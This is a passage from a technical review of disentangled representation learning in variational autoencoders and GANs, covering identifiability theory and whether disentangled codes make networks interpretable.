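$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,A\,t + \beta \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/t)$$

The minimum is at $t = \beta/A$, or at $t = 1$ if $\beta$ is as large as $A$ or larger. This gives the following amounts of information:

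| $\beta$ | Position (nats) | Rotation (nats) | Share of rotation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 0.55 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 67% |
| 4 | 1.26 | 0 | 100% |

With $\beta = 4$, rotation is no longer worth encoding, because recovering half of its variance would improve the reconstruction term by 0.75 but add 1.39 to the penalty. The encoder therefore outputs mean 0 and spread 1 in the rotation dimension for every picture, and the decoder draws every shape at the average angle. The position dimension still tracks only position, so the code remains disentangled, but it no longer contains any information about rotation.

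In *Where and What?*, Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) present a score that needs no labels and favours networks in which the picture changes in a visually simple way along each dimension. The score can overrate what they call "cheating models", networks that achieve disentanglement by encoding only some of the factors. Across 1,800 trained networks, the score's rank correlation with DCI disentanglement was 0.44. It rose to 0.72 when they kept only networks with more than four active dimensions.

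### Penalising only the dependence between dimensions

β-VAE loses information because its penalty combines several quantities, and only some of them have to do with separation. Chen and colleagues, who also proposed the mutual information gap, showed that the penalty, averaged over the dataset, is a sum of three terms:

$$\underbrace{I_q(z;n)}_{\text{index-code mutual information}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)}_{\text{total correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)}_{\text{dimension-wise divergence}}$$

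Here $n$ is the index of a picture in the dataset, and $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over all pictures. The index-code mutual information measures how much a code reveals about which picture it came from. Total correlation measures how strongly the latent dimensions depend on each other, and it is zero only if they are independent. The dimension-wise divergence measures how far the distribution of each dimension's values over the whole dataset is from the standard normal distribution.

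In the example with position and rotation, the two dimensions are already independent and follow the standard bell curve over the whole dataset, so the last two terms are zero and the penalty consists entirely of the mutual information. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 4 therefore removes rotation from the code without making the dimensions any more independent. If the factor of 4 applied only to total correlation, the best code would be the same as with $\beta = 1$, and it would still carry 0.55 nats about rotation.

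β-TCVAE, by Chen and colleagues, and FactorVAE, by Kim and Mnih, both put extra weight on the total correlation. β-TCVAE multiplies it by $\beta$ and leaves the other two terms of the penalty at their ordinary weight. FactorVAE subtracts $\gamma$ times the total correlation from the ordinary objective. Because the ordinary objective already subtracts the total correlation once, the two objectives are the same when $\beta = 1 + \gamma$.

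The two methods differ in how they estimate total correlation, which depends on the codes of the entire dataset. Chen and colleagues use a weighted formula on small batches of images. Kim and Mnih take a batch of codes and shuffle the values of each dimension among the images, which breaks any dependence between dimensions. They train another network, the discriminator, to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, and the better it does this, the higher the estimate. In Kim and Mnih's experiments, the discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation, but the true value still fell during training.

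On dSprites, FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 on a corrected measure that Kim and Mnih designed, against about 0.73 for β-VAE at a similar reconstruction error. Both networks found position and size but had difficulty with rotation, and neither captured shape reliably. On pictures of three-dimensional scenes, their best average scores were similar, but FactorVAE had a slightly lower reconstruction error (3,515 against 3,570). Chen and colleagues found that a very high $\beta$ made the code of β-VAE less useful, whereas β-TCVAE continued to get higher scores on the mutual information gap. They scored size, rotation and position on dSprites and treated shape as noise, so their comparison leaves out the factor that Kim and Mnih's networks had the most trouble with.

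Researchers still disagree about the role of the mutual information term. Chen and colleagues found that removing its penalty made no significant difference, so the penalty appears to do little harm at its ordinary weight, and the harm seems to come from increasing it. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) treats total correlation as the term that produces disentanglement, while *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) calls the role of mutual information controversial.

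A low total correlation also doesn't guarantee a useful code or separate factors. If no dimension carries information about the input, the total correlation is zero but the code is useless, so Kim and Mnih compare networks at the same reconstruction error. Independent dimensions can still mix factors, as the previous section showed with size and position.

### InfoGAN's recoverable codes

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016), which came before β-VAE, uses a different kind of generative network, the generative adversarial network. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. The generator improves by fooling the discriminator. This kind of network has no encoder, and its training doesn't require any single random number to have a meaning.

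Chen, Duan and colleagues divided the generator's input into unstructured noise and a short code $c$. An ordinary generator is free to ignore the code, so they added a recognition network $Q$ that tries to work out the code from the finished image $x$. Training rewards the generator and $Q$ together for

$$L_I = \mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c|x)\big] + H(c) \le I(c;x)$$

where $H(c)$ is the entropy of the code. This quantity can never exceed the mutual information between code and image, so raising it guarantees that the image carries at least that much information about the code. Take a code with ten equally likely values, whose entropy is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats. If images contain no trace of the code, $Q$ can do no better than give each value a probability of one tenth, and the reward is $-2.30 + 2.30 = 0$. If $Q$ always identifies the value with certainty, the reward is 2.30.

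With handwritten digits, the reward quickly reached about 2.30, while a generator trained without it put little information about the code into its images. Changing the ten-valued code mostly changed which digit appeared. When Chen, Duan and colleagues matched each value to a digit and used the code as a classifier, it misclassified 5 percent of images, although training used no labels. Two continuous codes controlled the digit's slant and width. On computer-drawn faces, InfoGAN learned codes for head angle, elevation and lighting, as well as face width, which nobody had labelled.

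Making the codes recoverable from the image doesn't ensure that each one controls a single factor. If one code set slant plus width and another set slant minus width, $Q$ could still recover both. InfoGAN also seems fragile. Kim and Mnih tested a more stable version on dSprites, with four continuous codes and one three-valued code intended for shape. It learned only size properly, and some information about position ended up in the shape code. They suspect that InfoGAN is sensitive to the network's architecture, which they had not tuned extensively.

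### bfVAE and the cost of separation

Lang, Rahman and Liu, in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (March 2026), combined the main ideas in one network, bfVAE. Training minimises, on average over the dataset,

$$\text{reconstruction error} + \beta\,\big|\mathrm{KL} - C\big| + \gamma\,\mathrm{TC}$$

where KL is the penalty from the ordinary objective and TC is the total correlation. The number $C$ is a target for the amount of information, an idea from Burgess and colleagues. It starts at 0 and rises during training. With $C = 0$ and $\gamma = 0$ the formula is β-VAE, and with $C = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ it is FactorVAE. A large $\beta$ now has a different effect, because it holds the information close to the target instead of pushing it towards zero.

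Lang and colleagues compared bfVAE with five other variational autoencoders on seven datasets, five of them tables of measurements and two of them collections of images. On CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, four of the networks gave these results:

| Network | Informative dimensions (most in five runs) | Reconstruction error | Separation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 10.16 | 0.029 |
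| FactorVAE | 8 | 10.36 | 0.052 |
| β-VAE, $\beta = 150$ | 1 | 19.58 | 0 |
| bfVAE, $\beta = 100$, $C = 125$ | 14 | 11.07 | 0.116 |

The β-VAE kept only one informative dimension, an extreme case of the silent dimensions in the invented example. bfVAE had a similarly large $\beta$ but kept 14 dimensions because of the target. Separation still made its reconstructions slightly worse than those of the ordinary network. On handwritten digits, though, bfVAE had the highest separation index and the lowest reconstruction error.

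Lang and colleagues devised the separation index, which compares which pixels, or which columns of a table, change when each dimension varies. It does not need a list of factors, so it can be used on real data, but it is a questionable measure of disentanglement for images. Resizing a sprite changes many of the same pixels as rotating it, so even a perfectly disentangled code for dSprites would not get a perfect score.

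Lang and colleagues could also apply the older measures to two artificial tables with known factors. For the smaller table, bfVAE scored 0.99 on Kim and Mnih's measure, against 0.90 for FactorVAE and 0.89 for β-VAE. For the larger one, bfVAE, FactorVAE and two other networks all scored 1.00. bfVAE also reconstructed both tables much better than the ordinary network did, but its $\beta$ was only 0.05 and 0.3 in these tests, and part of that gain probably comes from the weaker penalty. The β-VAEs had $\beta$ at 0.03 and 0.05, far below the values above 1 that Higgins and colleagues recommend, so these results are weak evidence about β-VAE in its usual form.

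### Does a disentangled code explain the network?

Gilpin and colleagues list β-VAE and InfoGAN among explanation-producing networks. A disentangled code can explain its network only if each dimension tracks one factor, the output depends on the code, and people can follow how the code leads to the output.

The dimensions track single factors only approximately, even on dSprites. The β-VAE that scored 99.2 percent used two dimensions for rotation, which seem to hold a sine and a cosine. During a full turn, these values went through one cycle for a heart, two for an ellipse, and four for a square, because a square looks the same after every quarter turn. A reader therefore has to know the shape to work out the rotation from these values. No network that sees only the picture could avoid this for the square, but by the exact definition of disentanglement these dimensions depend on two factors,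 shape and rotation.

Photographs usually come with no list of factors to check against, so researchers change one dimension at a time, look at the resulting pictures and name the dimension. Higgins and colleagues describe one dimension of their network for celebrity photographs as a transition from an elderly man to a younger woman, which combines age and sex. Kim and Mnih add that such inspections give little idea of whether another training run would produce the same dimensions.

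Showing that the output depends on the code is much easier. The decoder of a variational autoencoder receives only the code, so any difference between its pictures must come from the code. In the terms of the first section, nativeness holds by design, and the code as a whole fully covers the decoder's output. It doesn't cover everything in the original photograph, because the decoder can't reproduce details that the encoder dropped. In InfoGAN, noise also affects the image, so a description of the code leaves out whatever the noise contributes. The InfoGAN that Higgins and colleagues trained on dSprites had five code values and five noise values.

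Interventions on the code give reliable results only at values for which the decoder has learned to generate images. Some interventions on Kim and Mnih's version of InfoGAN produced blank images. Chen, Duan and colleagues had better results with handwritten digits. They trained their continuous codes on values between -1 and 1, and the digits' slant and width still changed sensibly when the codes ranged from -2 to 2.

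The step from code to picture is the hardest part to follow. The decoder that Higgins and colleagues used for dSprites has about 7.8 million weights between its ten inputs and its 4,096 pixels. Someone who knows what the dimensions mean can predict that raising one of them will make the sprite larger. This makes the explanation more complete, but it doesn't show how the layers in between turn the number into an outline, or when they will fail to. The heatmaps that Lang and colleagues compute have the same limit. They show how much each pixel varies when one dimension changes, but not the calculation behind that change.

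In the terms that Gilpin and colleagues use, a disentangled code explains the network's representation but not its processing.

### When a classifier uses the code

Even a complete account of the decoder would explain only how the network generates its outputs. Lang and colleagues trained a version of bfVAE on the measurements and quality scores of white wines. When they varied the score, the alcohol content of the generated wines changed most, followed by density, volatile acidity and chlorides. A classifier that predicts quality from the measurements might rely on these four properties or mainly on sulphates, and the generative network would be the same either way.

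A classifier can also take the code as its input. Higgins and colleagues argue that a disentangled code makes very simple linear classifiers sufficient, and that this provides interpretability. The argument is good if the classifier is linear, because its score is then a weighted sum of the latent dimensions and anyone can see how much each one contributes.

People can put any classifier on top of a disentangled code, including an opaque one like the discriminator in FactorVAE. This discriminator takes the ten latent dimensions and classifies the code as real or shuffled, using six layers of 1,000 units and about five million weights. Even if all ten inputs had perfectly clear meanings, they would not reveal the rule the discriminator uses to classify the code.

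A classifier may also use only part of the code. Kim and Mnih regard this as an advantage of disentanglement, because a task that doesn't depend on lighting, for example, can leave out the lighting dimension, but it is a problem when the code serves as an explanation. Suppose a classifier labels sprites as hearts or squares, and a user sees the label "heart" next to the code for a large shape in the upper left corner. The description may be correct even though the classifier uses neither size nor position. The user could find this out by changing the values for size and position and running the classifier again, but not by reading the code.

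## Why data alone cannot determine the factors

The networks in the previous section learn from unlabeled pictures, and even an unlimited supply of pictures would not be enough to identify the factors that produced the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can learn disentangled representations without supervision unless both the method and the data satisfy further assumptions. For any set of two or more independent, continuous factors, infinitely many other sets produce the same data, with each new factor depending on all the original ones.

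The simplest case is the earlier example of size and horizontal position, two independent factors that each follow a bell curve. Call them $z_1$ and $z_2$, give each a standard normal distribution, and let a decoder $g$ draw the picture $x = g(z_1, z_2)$. Rotating the two factors by 45 degrees gives

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The joint density of the old factors is $\frac{1}{2\pi} e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation changes neither that distance nor any area, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ have the same joint density and are also independent standard normal factors. A second decoder can undo the rotation before it draws:

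$$g'(u_1, u_2) = g\!\left(\frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt{2}},\ \frac{u_2 - u_1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Both decoders produce every picture with the same probability. But a sprite with $z = (1, 1)$ has $u = (0, 1.41)$, and raising only its size to 2 changes both numbers in $u$, giving $(0.71, 2.12)$. A code that is disentangled for one pair of factors is therefore entangled for the other, and we cannot tell from any number of pictures which pair is the true one.

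### The general proof

The normal distribution makes this easy because it looks the same from every direction. If the factors were uniform on a square, a rotation would turn the square into a diamond and the data would give it away. The general proof avoids this by converting the factors to normal ones first:

1. Replace each factor by its cumulative probability, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
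2. Convert each uniform value into a standard normal one.
3. Multiply the result by an orthogonal matrix $A$ (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones, because step 3 turns independent standard normal values into new independent standard normal values. Only step 3 combines different factors. The effect of old factor $j$ on new factor $i$ is therefore $A_{ij}$ times a nonzero number, so every new factor depends on every old one.

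For two factors, a suitable matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

When the factors are uniform between 0 and 1, the point (0.5, 0.5) maps to itself. Raising only the second factor to 0.9 gives (0.15, 0.22), so both new values change. The proof includes a formula that yields infinitely many such matrices for any number of factors.

A similar result was already known for nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent factors from an unknown nonlinear mixture. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) note that, given any two observed variables, one can construct a function of both that is independent of the first. If independence were the only test, a single pixel could therefore count as an underlying factor.

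*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) shows that the problem arises whether the factors are dependent or independent, as long as their distribution is the same for every data item. The proof by Locatello and colleagues assumes continuous factors, so it doesn't cover the three shapes in dSprites. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proves that observations alone can determine discrete factors, up to the order of the factors and the names of their values, if the generator satisfies certain restrictions.

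The theorem concerns arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that a method can use. A method succeeds if it favors some solutions over others and the true factors happen to be among those it favors. Such built-in preferences are called inductive biases.

### Fourteen thousand networks

To find out whether existing methods have the right biases, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks on seven datasets. In 2020 they extended the study to more than 14,000 networks, on which they also tested the measures of disentanglement. They compared six variants of the variational autoencoder, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE. They trained each variant at six penalty strengths, using 50 random seeds for each strength. The seeds determine chance elements such as the initial weights. All networks had the same architecture and ten latent dimensions. The extended study used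 dSprites, three harder variants of it, and four collections of objects and scenes, including one of real images of a robotic arm.

No method was consistently the best. On average, the choice of method explained 37 percent of the variation in the scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent. The remaining 41 percent came from the random seed, so a lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. For DCI disentanglement, the seed's share was 10 percent on SmallNORB, a set of object images, but 58 percent on a version of dSprites with noisy backgrounds. Locatello and colleagues conclude that settings and seeds matter more than the method. This is true of the two combined, but the method explains more of the variation than penalty strength does.

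For most of the methods, a stronger penalty made the randomly drawn codes less correlated, as the designers intended. But researchers normally use the encoder's means as the representation, and in β-VAE and β-TCVAE a stronger penalty made the means more correlated.

Because the seed matters so much, a researcher needs a way to recognise a good run. Locatello and colleagues tried quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error and the estimated total correlation, and found no clear relation to the disentanglement scores. They also chose settings on one dataset and used them on another. With the same measure, the chosen settings did at least as well as random ones in 59.6 percent of trials, and with a different measure in 52.7 percent. Settings transferred consistently only from dSprites to its coloured version. Even a good setting wouldn't help tell a good seed from a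 bad one, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

The study also tested the common argument that disentanglement lets later classifiers learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the factors from each code, and divided the accuracy after 100 labelled examples by the accuracy after 10,000. Codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio. The one fairly clear exception was tree-based classifiers on a set of three-dimensional scenes.

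This is weaker evidence against disentanglement than it may seem, because few of the codes were well disentangled. How accurately the factors can be predicted also depends mainly on how much information a code holds, and less on how the code arranges it. Locatello and colleagues cite other work in which disentanglement did reduce the number of examples needed to learn puzzles that require reasoning about the factors in a sequence of images.

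### Auxiliary variables, pairs and labels

One way to make the factors identifiable is to observe something else along with each data item. Hyvärinen and colleagues call this an auxiliary variable $u$. It could be the time segment of a recording, a class label, or the sound that accompanies an image. They assume that the factors are independent of each other once $u$ is known:

$$\log p(z \mid u) = \sum_i q_i(z_i, u)$$

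An invented example shows how this rules out the 45-degree rotation. Suppose the pictures belong to two labelled classes. In the first class, size has a variance of 4 and position a variance of 1, and in the second class the variances are swapped. Within a class, the covariance of the rotated factors is half the difference between the variances of size and position, which is 1.5 in the first class and −1.5 in the second. The rotated factors are therefore dependent within each class, so the assumption rules them out. If the label had changed only the averages and left both variances at 1, the rotated factors would still be independent within each class, and the label would not help to rule them out.

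So $u$ must affect the factors strongly and in varied ways. Two classes are enough to rule out this one rotation, but ruling out every nonlinear mixture takes more. With $n$ factors, the condition that Hyvärinen and colleagues use requires at least $2n + 1$ different values of $u$, which is 11 for five factors. They say this condition is the only one of their assumptions that is neither weak nor natural.

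Their method trains a network to tell real pairs of $x$ and $u$ from pairs in which $u$ has been shuffled. With unlimited data, the network's hidden units recover the factors, each up to its own invertible rescaling. Khemakhem and colleagues achieve something similar with a variational autoencoder by replacing the fixed bell curve $p(z)$ with a distribution $p(z \mid u)$ that depends on the auxiliary variable. In some cases the recovered factors are still linearly mixed. They can often remove this mixing by excluding distributions in which, roughly speaking, only the mean changes.

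These guarantees assume ideal conditions. According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), the autoencoder version needs a generative model that can approximate any function, an encoder that can represent the exact distribution of codes for each input, infinite data, and training that finds the best possible solution. Neither approach establishes how many examples are enough, according to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026).

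Paired examples can help in a similar way. If two neighbouring frames of a video differ only in the sprite's position, one number changes in the true code, but both numbers change in the rotated code. A training method that favours codes with few changes would therefore rule out the rotated code. This adds the assumptions that most factors stay the same within a pair and that each factor changes separately in at least some pairs.

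Another kind of pair is two views of the same underlying factors. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) gives identifiability results for this case, and *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) treats it as closely related to the auxiliary variable. The views must differ in something other than the factors, since an identical copy adds no information.

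A few labels would also be enough to detect the rotation. A sprite's size correlates perfectly with $z_1$ but only at 0.71 with each of $u_1$ and $u_2$. Using labels adds the assumption that someone already knows what the factors are and can measure them correctly.

### Restricting the decoder

Researchers can restrict how the factors produce the data, rather than add information. For example, ordinary independent component analysis requires a linear decoder. Some results for nonlinear decoders require anchor features, which are observed variables that each depend on a single factor.

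Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, assume that different factors change the data in perpendicular directions:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}^{\!\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for all } i \neq j$$

In a picture, this means that the product of each pixel's responses to the two factors, summed over all pixels, is zero. Moving a bright symmetrical shape to the right brightens pixels at its right edge and darkens those at its left, while enlarging it brightens pixels at both edges. The products at the two edges cancel, so size and position satisfy the condition.

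Requiring the factors to have perpendicular effects is not enough to determine them. In an example from Simon and colleagues, a ball's position on a field can be described by horizontal and vertical coordinates or by distance and direction from the centre, and both descriptions meet this requirement. They therefore also assume that every combination of factor values is possible. On a rectangular field, this selects the horizontal and vertical coordinates, because the ball can be farther from the centre toward a corner than toward a side. On a round field, the same assumption would seem to favour distance and direction, whichever description people find more natural. The factors may still be correlated. Altitude and temperature are correlated, for example, but they can vary separately, as in a heated room on a mountain.

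Under these assumptions and a further technical condition on how the perpendicular directions turn, Simon and colleagues prove that the data determine the factors up to order and rescaling. They tested this on 720 networks with three, six or nine artificial factors. Networks without the perpendicularity constraint fitted the data well but consistently failed to recover the factors. Networks with the constraint often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors were dependent. One measure of recovery, the mean correlation coefficient, can be too high for dependent factors, but a second measure, which reaches zero only for a correct solution, supports the same conclusion.

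Simon and colleagues' result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, although they present it as a challenge. Their result applies only to a restricted class of generators, whereas the theorem is about arbitrary ones. Nobody knows how many real datasets come from generators in that class, and checking a dataset would require knowing its true generator.

The same idea helps explain why β-VAE separates factors as often as it does. Its encoder adds noise to each latent dimension separately, and earlier work had shown that this tends to make the dimensions' effects on the decoder's output perpendicular. Simon and colleagues replaced this noise with a more flexible kind that can be correlated across dimensions, and changed nothing else in the network or its training. Average DCI disentanglement fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on the three-dimensional scenes and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites, where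 the scores also varied a lot between seeds. If only independence between dimensions mattered, the more flexible network should have done better.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

A method could learn the same code in every training run and be wrong every time. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, therefore distinguish two properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if separate training runs $f$ and $f'$ agree, and structurally identifiable if each run agrees with the true factors $v$. In both cases they allow a simple transformation $h$, such as a rotation or a reordering, and a small error $\epsilon$:

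$$\|f - h \circ f'\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{(statistical)}, \qquad \|h \circ f - v\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{(structural)}$$

Nelson and colleagues prove that runs with the same outputs agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift if the decoder roughly preserves distances, so that equal steps in the code cause changes of similar size in the output. If the decoder stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$, the error is at most $\sqrt{2L + L^2}$ times a constant. The guarantee weakens quickly as $L$ grows, since the square root is 0.14 for $L = 0.01$ and 0.46 for $L = 0.1$.

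This leads to a simple method that starts by training a plain autoencoder, which learns only to compress and reconstruct its input. Whitening the code then makes its dimensions uncorrelated and equally variable, and linear independent component analysis removes the remaining rotation. The result approximately matches the true factors, not just the results of other runs, if three more assumptions hold: the true generator also roughly preserves distances, the factors are independent and not normally distributed, and the reconstruction is perfect. A white square moving across a black picture meets the first assumption, because every step of the same length changes the same number of pixels.

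In existing networks, runs agree only partly. Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The average distance between their codes, as a fraction of the code's overall extent, was 0.219 after only reordering the dimensions and 0.150 after the best possible rotation. Independent component analysis, which doesn't use the other network's code, reduced the distance to 0.202, closing a quarter of the gap. It closed 40 percent of the corresponding gap for two image classifiers and nearly 60 percent for masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images. Individual dimensions therefore still differ substantially between runs.

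On four image datasets with known factors, the recipe raised the average score for modularity (whether each dimension encodes only one factor) from 0.39 for the plain autoencoder to 0.65. In earlier work with the same protocol, β-VAE scored 0.59 and β-TCVAE 0.58. On images of a real robot, however, β-TCVAE scored 0.51 and the recipe 0.44. Nelson and colleagues used the true factors to choose the best training settings, so these are best-case results, and the problem of selecting a network without labels remains.

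They then applied the recipe to a large network for microscope images of cells, where differences between laboratory plates can hide the effect of disabling a gene. They tested whether a classifier could recognise the treated cells on plates that were not in its training data. For the gene MTOR, the classifier's score (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.663 to 0.690 with whitening and to 0.705 with independent component analysis. A random rotation after whitening gave only 0.679, so the particular directions matter. It is harder to say whether these directions are the true biological factors, because nobody has a list of those factors to compare them with.

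### What predictions reveal about a classifier's code

Labels for the final task don't determine the factors either. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, divides a classifier into a representation $h$ and a head $c$ that maps it to a prediction, $f(x) = c(h(x))$. A "fibre" is the set of all pairs $(h, c)$ that give the same predictions. The predictions determine a property of the representation, such as whether it is disentangled, only if that property is the same for every permitted pair in the fibre.

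A simple construction shows how easily this fails. Add any extra information $q(x)$ to the representation and let the head ignore it:

$$h^q(x) = (h(x), q(x)), \qquad c^q(a, b) = c(a)$$

Every prediction stays the same, but the representation now contains $q(x)$. Sevetlidis did this with a classifier of household objects by adding a label for the image's style to the representation. The accuracy of a second classifier, trained to predict the style from the representation, rose from 66.7 to 100 percent, while the object predictions did not change. The construction guarantees this result, so it illustrates the criterion but does not show how often training produces such codes.

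In a more practical comparison, Sevetlidis trained image classifiers in several ways on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land or water backgrounds, and matched them for accuracy. Ordinary training gave 87.7 percent accuracy and a representation that used about 36 effective dimensions. Training with a narrow layer gave 88.3 percent accuracy and used about two. The background could be predicted with 82.1 percent accuracy from the narrow network's representation, compared with 88.7 percent from the ordinarily trained network's.

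Restricting the head can again remove the ambiguity. If the head gives different outputs for any two different representations, and flipping a photograph never changes the prediction, then flipping cannot change the representation either. Ordinary classifiers don't meet the condition on the head, because they map many different representations to the same label.

### Different explanations of the same predictions

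Two networks can therefore make the same predictions and have different explanations that are both faithful. Suppose network A uses size and position from the first example and computes the score $3z_1 + z_2$. Network B uses the rotated factors and computes $1.41u_1 + 2.83u_2$, which is the same score for every picture. For a sprite with $z = (1, 1)$, both arrive at 4:

| Network | First contribution | Second contribution | Score |
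|---|---|---|---|
| A | size: 3 | position: 1 | 4 |
| B | $u_1$: 0 | $u_2$: 4 | 4 |

Setting size to zero in network A lowers the score to 1, as its explanation predicts. Setting $u_2$ to zero in network B lowers the score to 0, as that network's explanation predicts. In the first section's terms, both explanations have nativeness, agreement and full coverage. They differ because the networks compute the same function from different internal values.

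An unfaithful explanation is a different fault. A's explanation would be unfaithful to network B, even though it gives the right scores, because B has no single variable for size. Calling $u_2$ "size" would also be wrong, because $u_2$ rises just as much when the sprite moves right.

Interventions on a single network can detect both of these errors, but finding out whether another equally accurate network would use different factors takes at least a second training run. The answer may not matter to someone who wants to know why one network rejected a photograph, because a faithful explanation of that network is enough. It matters to a biologist who hopes to use a network to learn which factors shape the cells in a set of images, because another run might fit the same images with different factors.

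## Whether people can understand disentangled dimensions

It is reasonable to call disentangled codes easier to understand only if people know the factor that each latent dimension holds and have a word for it, can follow how the dimension's value changes with the factor, and can keep track of all the dimensions at once. The definition of disentanglement requires none of this, and the usual scores don't measure it. Researchers often call these codes easier to understand because each dimension holds one meaningful factor.

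A representation can score almost perfectly on a disentanglement measure and still look poor to a person. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) reports that three variational autoencoders scored close to the maximum on dSprites with Higgins and colleagues' measure. But in the generated pictures, usually only two of five dimensions seemed well learned, and even those may have been entangled.

### Attaching a name to a dimension

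A dimension is easy to understand if people can give it a name they already use, such as "size". In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) use a thought experiment to explain what this requires. A person has one knob for each factor they understand, and a display showing the values of the network's latent dimensions. If they can turn the size knob and work out which number changes, and how, they can call that number "size" too.

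For this to work, each dimension $M_j$ must have the form

$$M_j = \mu_j(G_{\pi(j)}, N_j)$$

where $G_{\pi(j)}$ is a single factor, $N_j$ is noise, and $\mu_j$ is the function that turns them into a number. Changing any other factor must leave $M_j$ as it is, which Marconato and colleagues prove is equivalent to disentanglement. They also require $\mu_j$ to be monotonic on average over the noise, meaning that the number either always rises or always falls as the factor grows.

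This second requirement rules out scrambled values, like those of the horizontal positions in an earlier example. Suppose two codes each use one dimension for the six sizes in dSprites:

| Size of the sprite | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in code A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Value in code B | 40 | 10 | 60 | 20 | 50 | 30 |

Both codes are perfectly disentangled and equally informative, but someone who has seen the number in code B go from 40 to 10 to 60 can't predict the next number. With six sizes, a person could still list the number for each size, but if size varied continuously and the shuffling were just as arbitrary, no list could cover every size.

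A code can violate monotonicity and still be understandable. For example, a sine and a cosine can represent an angle, even though each both rises and falls during a full turn. Marconato and colleagues therefore also allow a group of dimensions to represent a group of factors jointly, as when distance and direction describe a position, provided that a person can anticipate how the group will change. A map that bends the grid of positions might be reversible but still too complicated to follow. Marconato and colleagues give no formula for what a person can anticipate, because it depends on the person's knowledge and mental limits, and they leave it to user studies.

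### Factors without everyday names

Marconato and colleagues also distinguish the concepts a person uses from the factors that generate the data. Biological processes that most people know little about make an apple look ripe. People would describe the apple as red, but that description is not a cause of its appearance. A colour-blind person can't see some differences in wavelength that affect a picture. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" to understand a diagnosis, but the word is useless to most patients. A code can therefore be understandable to one person and not to another.

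Whitney (2016), in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, gives examples of true factors that have no everyday names. The best single number for predicting stock prices might combine opinion in the news, consumer confidence and the chance that the US Federal Reserve will raise interest rates. Separate numbers for these three would be easier to understand but might represent the market's real factors of variation less accurately.

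Whitney's other example is an imaginary set of videos in which the colour of every pixel shifts in proportion to the number of letters in the Arabic name of the object shown. The most disentangled code would follow this rule, but most English speakers would learn more from a plain list of objects and their colour changes.

These are thought experiments, so they can't show how often real data have such factors. The microscope images of cells in the previous section plausibly have them.

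### An automatic measure of interpretability

Disentanglement and understanding could still go together in practice, even if neither guarantees the other. In *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) looked for such a link in recommender systems, which suggest items such as films or books and can represent each user's tastes as a short code. They compared five of these systems on four datasets, covering CDs, films, children's books and Yelp reviews. Nobody knows the true factors behind people's tastes, so the researchers used groups of item categories instead. They counted a user as having a factor if at least half of the user's items belonged to that group.

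For each factor, they trained a classifier to predict from the code whether a user had that factor. They computed DCI disentanglement from the importance of each dimension to these classifiers, then re-estimated importance by applying LIME and a related method, SHAP, to the same classifiers. Their interpretability score is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the classifiers' importance profiles. It is 1 if no two classifiers rely on the same dimension and 0 if they all rely on the same dimensions in the same proportions.

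The correlation between disentanglement and this score was strong, between 0.51 and 0.95. But much of it may come from the way the two measures work, as a small invented case shows. Suppose there are two factors and two dimensions. One classifier gives 90 percent of the importance to the first dimension and 10 percent to the second, and the other classifier does the reverse. By the DCI formula, both dimensions have a disentanglement of 0.53. If LIME finds the same importances, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two profiles is

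$$1 + 0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.53$$

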